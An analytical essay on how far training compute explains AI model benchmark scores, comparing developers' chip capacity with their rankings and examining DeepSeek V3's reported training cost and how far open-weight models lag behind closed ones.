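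log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)). Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. The period term measures improvements that all developers share. The developer term measures the "secret sauce", which is whatever lets one company get more from the same compute, such as better data or a larger model to learn from. The remainder is specific to each model.

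Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, but their advantage was mostly in small models, so neither had the best model. The coefficients imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used compute 9 to 13 times as efficiently as small developers, but the margins of error are too wide to distinguish them from small developers or from one another.

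The study's two main percentages measure different things. Across all 809 models, the company accounts for 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in scores (up to 34 per cent in some subsets), training compute accounts for 32 per cent, and almost half remains unexplained. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from splitting up the score of a single top model. Compute's share was 77 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period with a score of 30.2 per cent, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last with a score of 84.6 per cent.

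| Source of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the rise because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from its compute, date and developer. Both percentages can be right, because compute can explain nearly all the difference in capability between models trained with very different amounts of it, even if some developers get more from the same compute than others.

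### Why the spread of compute matters

In this dataset, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, a difference large enough to outweigh a developer's tenfold advantage in efficiency. Rivals at any one date differ much less in compute. Tripling compute adds 0.38 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 80 per cent to 85. But Mertens and colleagues also found that, after allowing for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. That gap adds 1.27 to the log-odds, so differences between individual models can easily outweigh a threefold difference in compute.

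Compute also seems to matter less for the largest models. Among the 61 largest from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds.

The 77 and 88 per cent figures also depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount for a language model. Starting at 10²² FLOP would give 52 and 81 per cent.

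The compute figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is doubtful because it is an outsider's estimate and roughly ten times what the comparison with Kimi K2 implied. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the coefficients stayed the same, compute's contribution to the rise would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, but it would still be the largest contribution.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model, and compute still contributed most. However, they put V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 280 trillion training tokens to use that much, so they probably counted all 671 billion parameters. Correcting this would divide V3's compute by 18 and reduce compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5. The study reports that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers,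 and the correction would raise that figure.

Even with perfect data, a correlation across models wouldn't show what extra chips would do for one company, because developers with more compute also tend to have more researchers and better training data. The developer term controls for advantages that stay constant, but not for those that grow with the company.

Good models also bring in money for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company was then due to double its spending on compute, from about $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter. If the developers with the most chips have the best models, that is partly because revenue from good models paid for the chips.

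### Capacity and rankings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five American developers used for research, training and inference. The table shows these estimates alongside each developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as of the same date.

| Developer | Capacity, million H100e (90% interval) | Best model | ECI |
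|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4 | 146.9 |

Without Meta, the companies are in the same order in both columns. But the comparison covers only four companies, several of the intervals overlap, and other rankings differ. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50 points on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, which puts Anthropic ahead of Google.

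On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the developers ranked in nearly the reverse order of their computing capacity. Stanford HAI gives March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. Arena measures voters' taste as well as the models' ability, but xAI, which has the least capacity of the five developers, rated above OpenAI, which has the most.

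The dates don't match perfectly either, because developers train a model months before they release it. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, but it started the year with about 390,000 H100e, compared with about 420,000 for Google DeepMind and 209,000 for Anthropic. Google may therefore have been ahead of OpenAI while both were developing the models in the table.

Meta is the clearest case of capacity without a leading model. Llama 4 Maverick scored 17 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on the ECI, more than a year's progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Meta spent much of 2025 hiring a new research team, and its next model on the index, Muse Spark, didn't appear until April 2026. It scored 152.6, only 6 points behind the leader. Meta had added chips and changed its staff and methods, so nobody can attribute the recovery to any one of these changes.

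### Anthropic and xAI

The estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes partly from an internal memo at OpenAI, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against 1.9 for OpenAI. By those figures Anthropic had about 74 per cent of OpenAI's capacity, but it spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year, or $6.8 billion. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference, including that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that over half of it probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's but do less arithmetic per watt.

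On either measure, Anthropic did well for its size. In June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the ECI with 162.5 points, just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, though their margins of error overlap. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter if it spread the money evenly. Anthropic's $6 billion for the second quarter was about half that. Some forecasters expected both companies to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which would make the comparison less striking for later models.

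xAI, which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI after its merger with SpaceX, shows that a huge site doesn't necessarily mean a large total. Its two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 550,000 H100e between them at the end of 2025, and it had little capacity elsewhere. Colossus 2 has since become the largest known AI data centre. At that time, however, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which served Anthropic, was probably larger than either Colossus site, with about 470,000. xAI doesn't use all of its sites for its own models either, since it has agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

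A smaller company can still run one very large training job. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 30 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would do that in a little over three months, and xAI had about three times that capacity at the end of 2025. Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3, which had been released three months earlier. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 3 points higher, probably without using more training compute.

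### The latest rankings

Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its index in October. The index averages nine sets of tests, with equal weight on office work, coding, science and general knowledge. 60 per cent of it now relies on questions or answers that developers can't see. The scores below are the highest published for each developer. The Google and Meta scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

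| Developer | Capacity at end of 2025, million H100e | Best model on the index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Meta | 1.00 | Muse Wonder | 50 |
| Moonshot | no estimate | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |

Anthropic has since moved well ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is presumably on the same version, since the article says the model passed Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, so its score of 57 may also be out of date.

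These rankings change much faster than anyone can build data centres. In late October, Google's best model was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 points and ranked behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within weeks Google was first, and then Anthropic was. The companies' relative capacity can't have changed much in that time, so the ranking at any moment partly reflects who released a model most recently.

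The order also varies by task. Tom's Hardware notes that Gemini 4 Carbon trails xAI's Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro on office work. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the Arena ratings for 16 to 22 November, in which Gemini 4 Carbon was first, Muse Wonder fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

### DeepSeek and the cost of a training run

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the first rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese developers, so their capacity is much less certain. ChinaTalk's central guess for all of China, 2.8 million H100e, is 1.6 times the estimate for OpenAI alone.

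DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many people took as proof that leading models no longer need much compute. The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The number of hours is believable because it implies an ordinary level of utilisation, whether measured against the chips' 16-bit or 8-bit peak speed. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of what the chips could do in that time at their 16-bit peak. It is a sixth of what they could do at their 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

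DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million figure left out its earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, the later training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, and the price of owning the chips, which would be about $61 million for 2,048 chips at $30,000 each. If the final run made up 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of research compute, the range Denain and Wu estimate for three other developers, all the research compute would cost $25 million to $58 million at the same rent. Comparing $5.6 million with the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025 is therefore misleading, because OpenAI's spending covered all its research and all its users.

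The reported training cost of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, is less well supported. A CNBC report quoted by Willison (2025) puts it at $4.6 million, citing one unnamed source. CNBC couldn't verify that number or DeepSeek's.

### How far behind are open models?

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the parameters of most of their models, so anyone with enough computer memory can run them. One way to measure how far these models lag is to compare each one's release date with that of the first model from any developer that scored at least as high, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI scores.

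| Open model | Released | ECI | First to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 |

The lag grew after R1 and has since shrunk, but the scores have margins of error of about 2 points either way, equivalent to almost two months of progress. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's best model on the index at the time. Chip limits may have a larger effect than a lag of four to nine months suggests, because trailing developers can learn from the leaders' results and sometimes train on their models' output.

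The gap looks larger on tests that developers can't see in advance. Artificial Analysis reports that the best open model trailed the best closed one by 12 points on version 5 of its test suite, up from 3 points. The new version replaced several public tests, so the increase may be due more to the tests than to the models. The 12-point figure also understates the gap for models that people could already download, because it is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had not yet released. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best downloadable models, scores 32 according to Tom's Hardware, 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

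### The missing training figures

Mertens and colleagues used the training compute of each model, and estimates of developers' capacity can't replace those figures. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish them for their 2026 releases, and Epoch AI says data on such models has been limited since early 2025. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether Claude Fable 5.2 leads because Anthropic trained it with more compute or because Anthropic used compute more effectively.

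Reports about hardware can only narrow the range of estimates for a model's training compute. For GPT-6 Astra, they are consistent with anything from about 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on utilisation. They also don't show how the compute was divided between learning from text and reinforcement learning, which can have very different effects on a model's scores.
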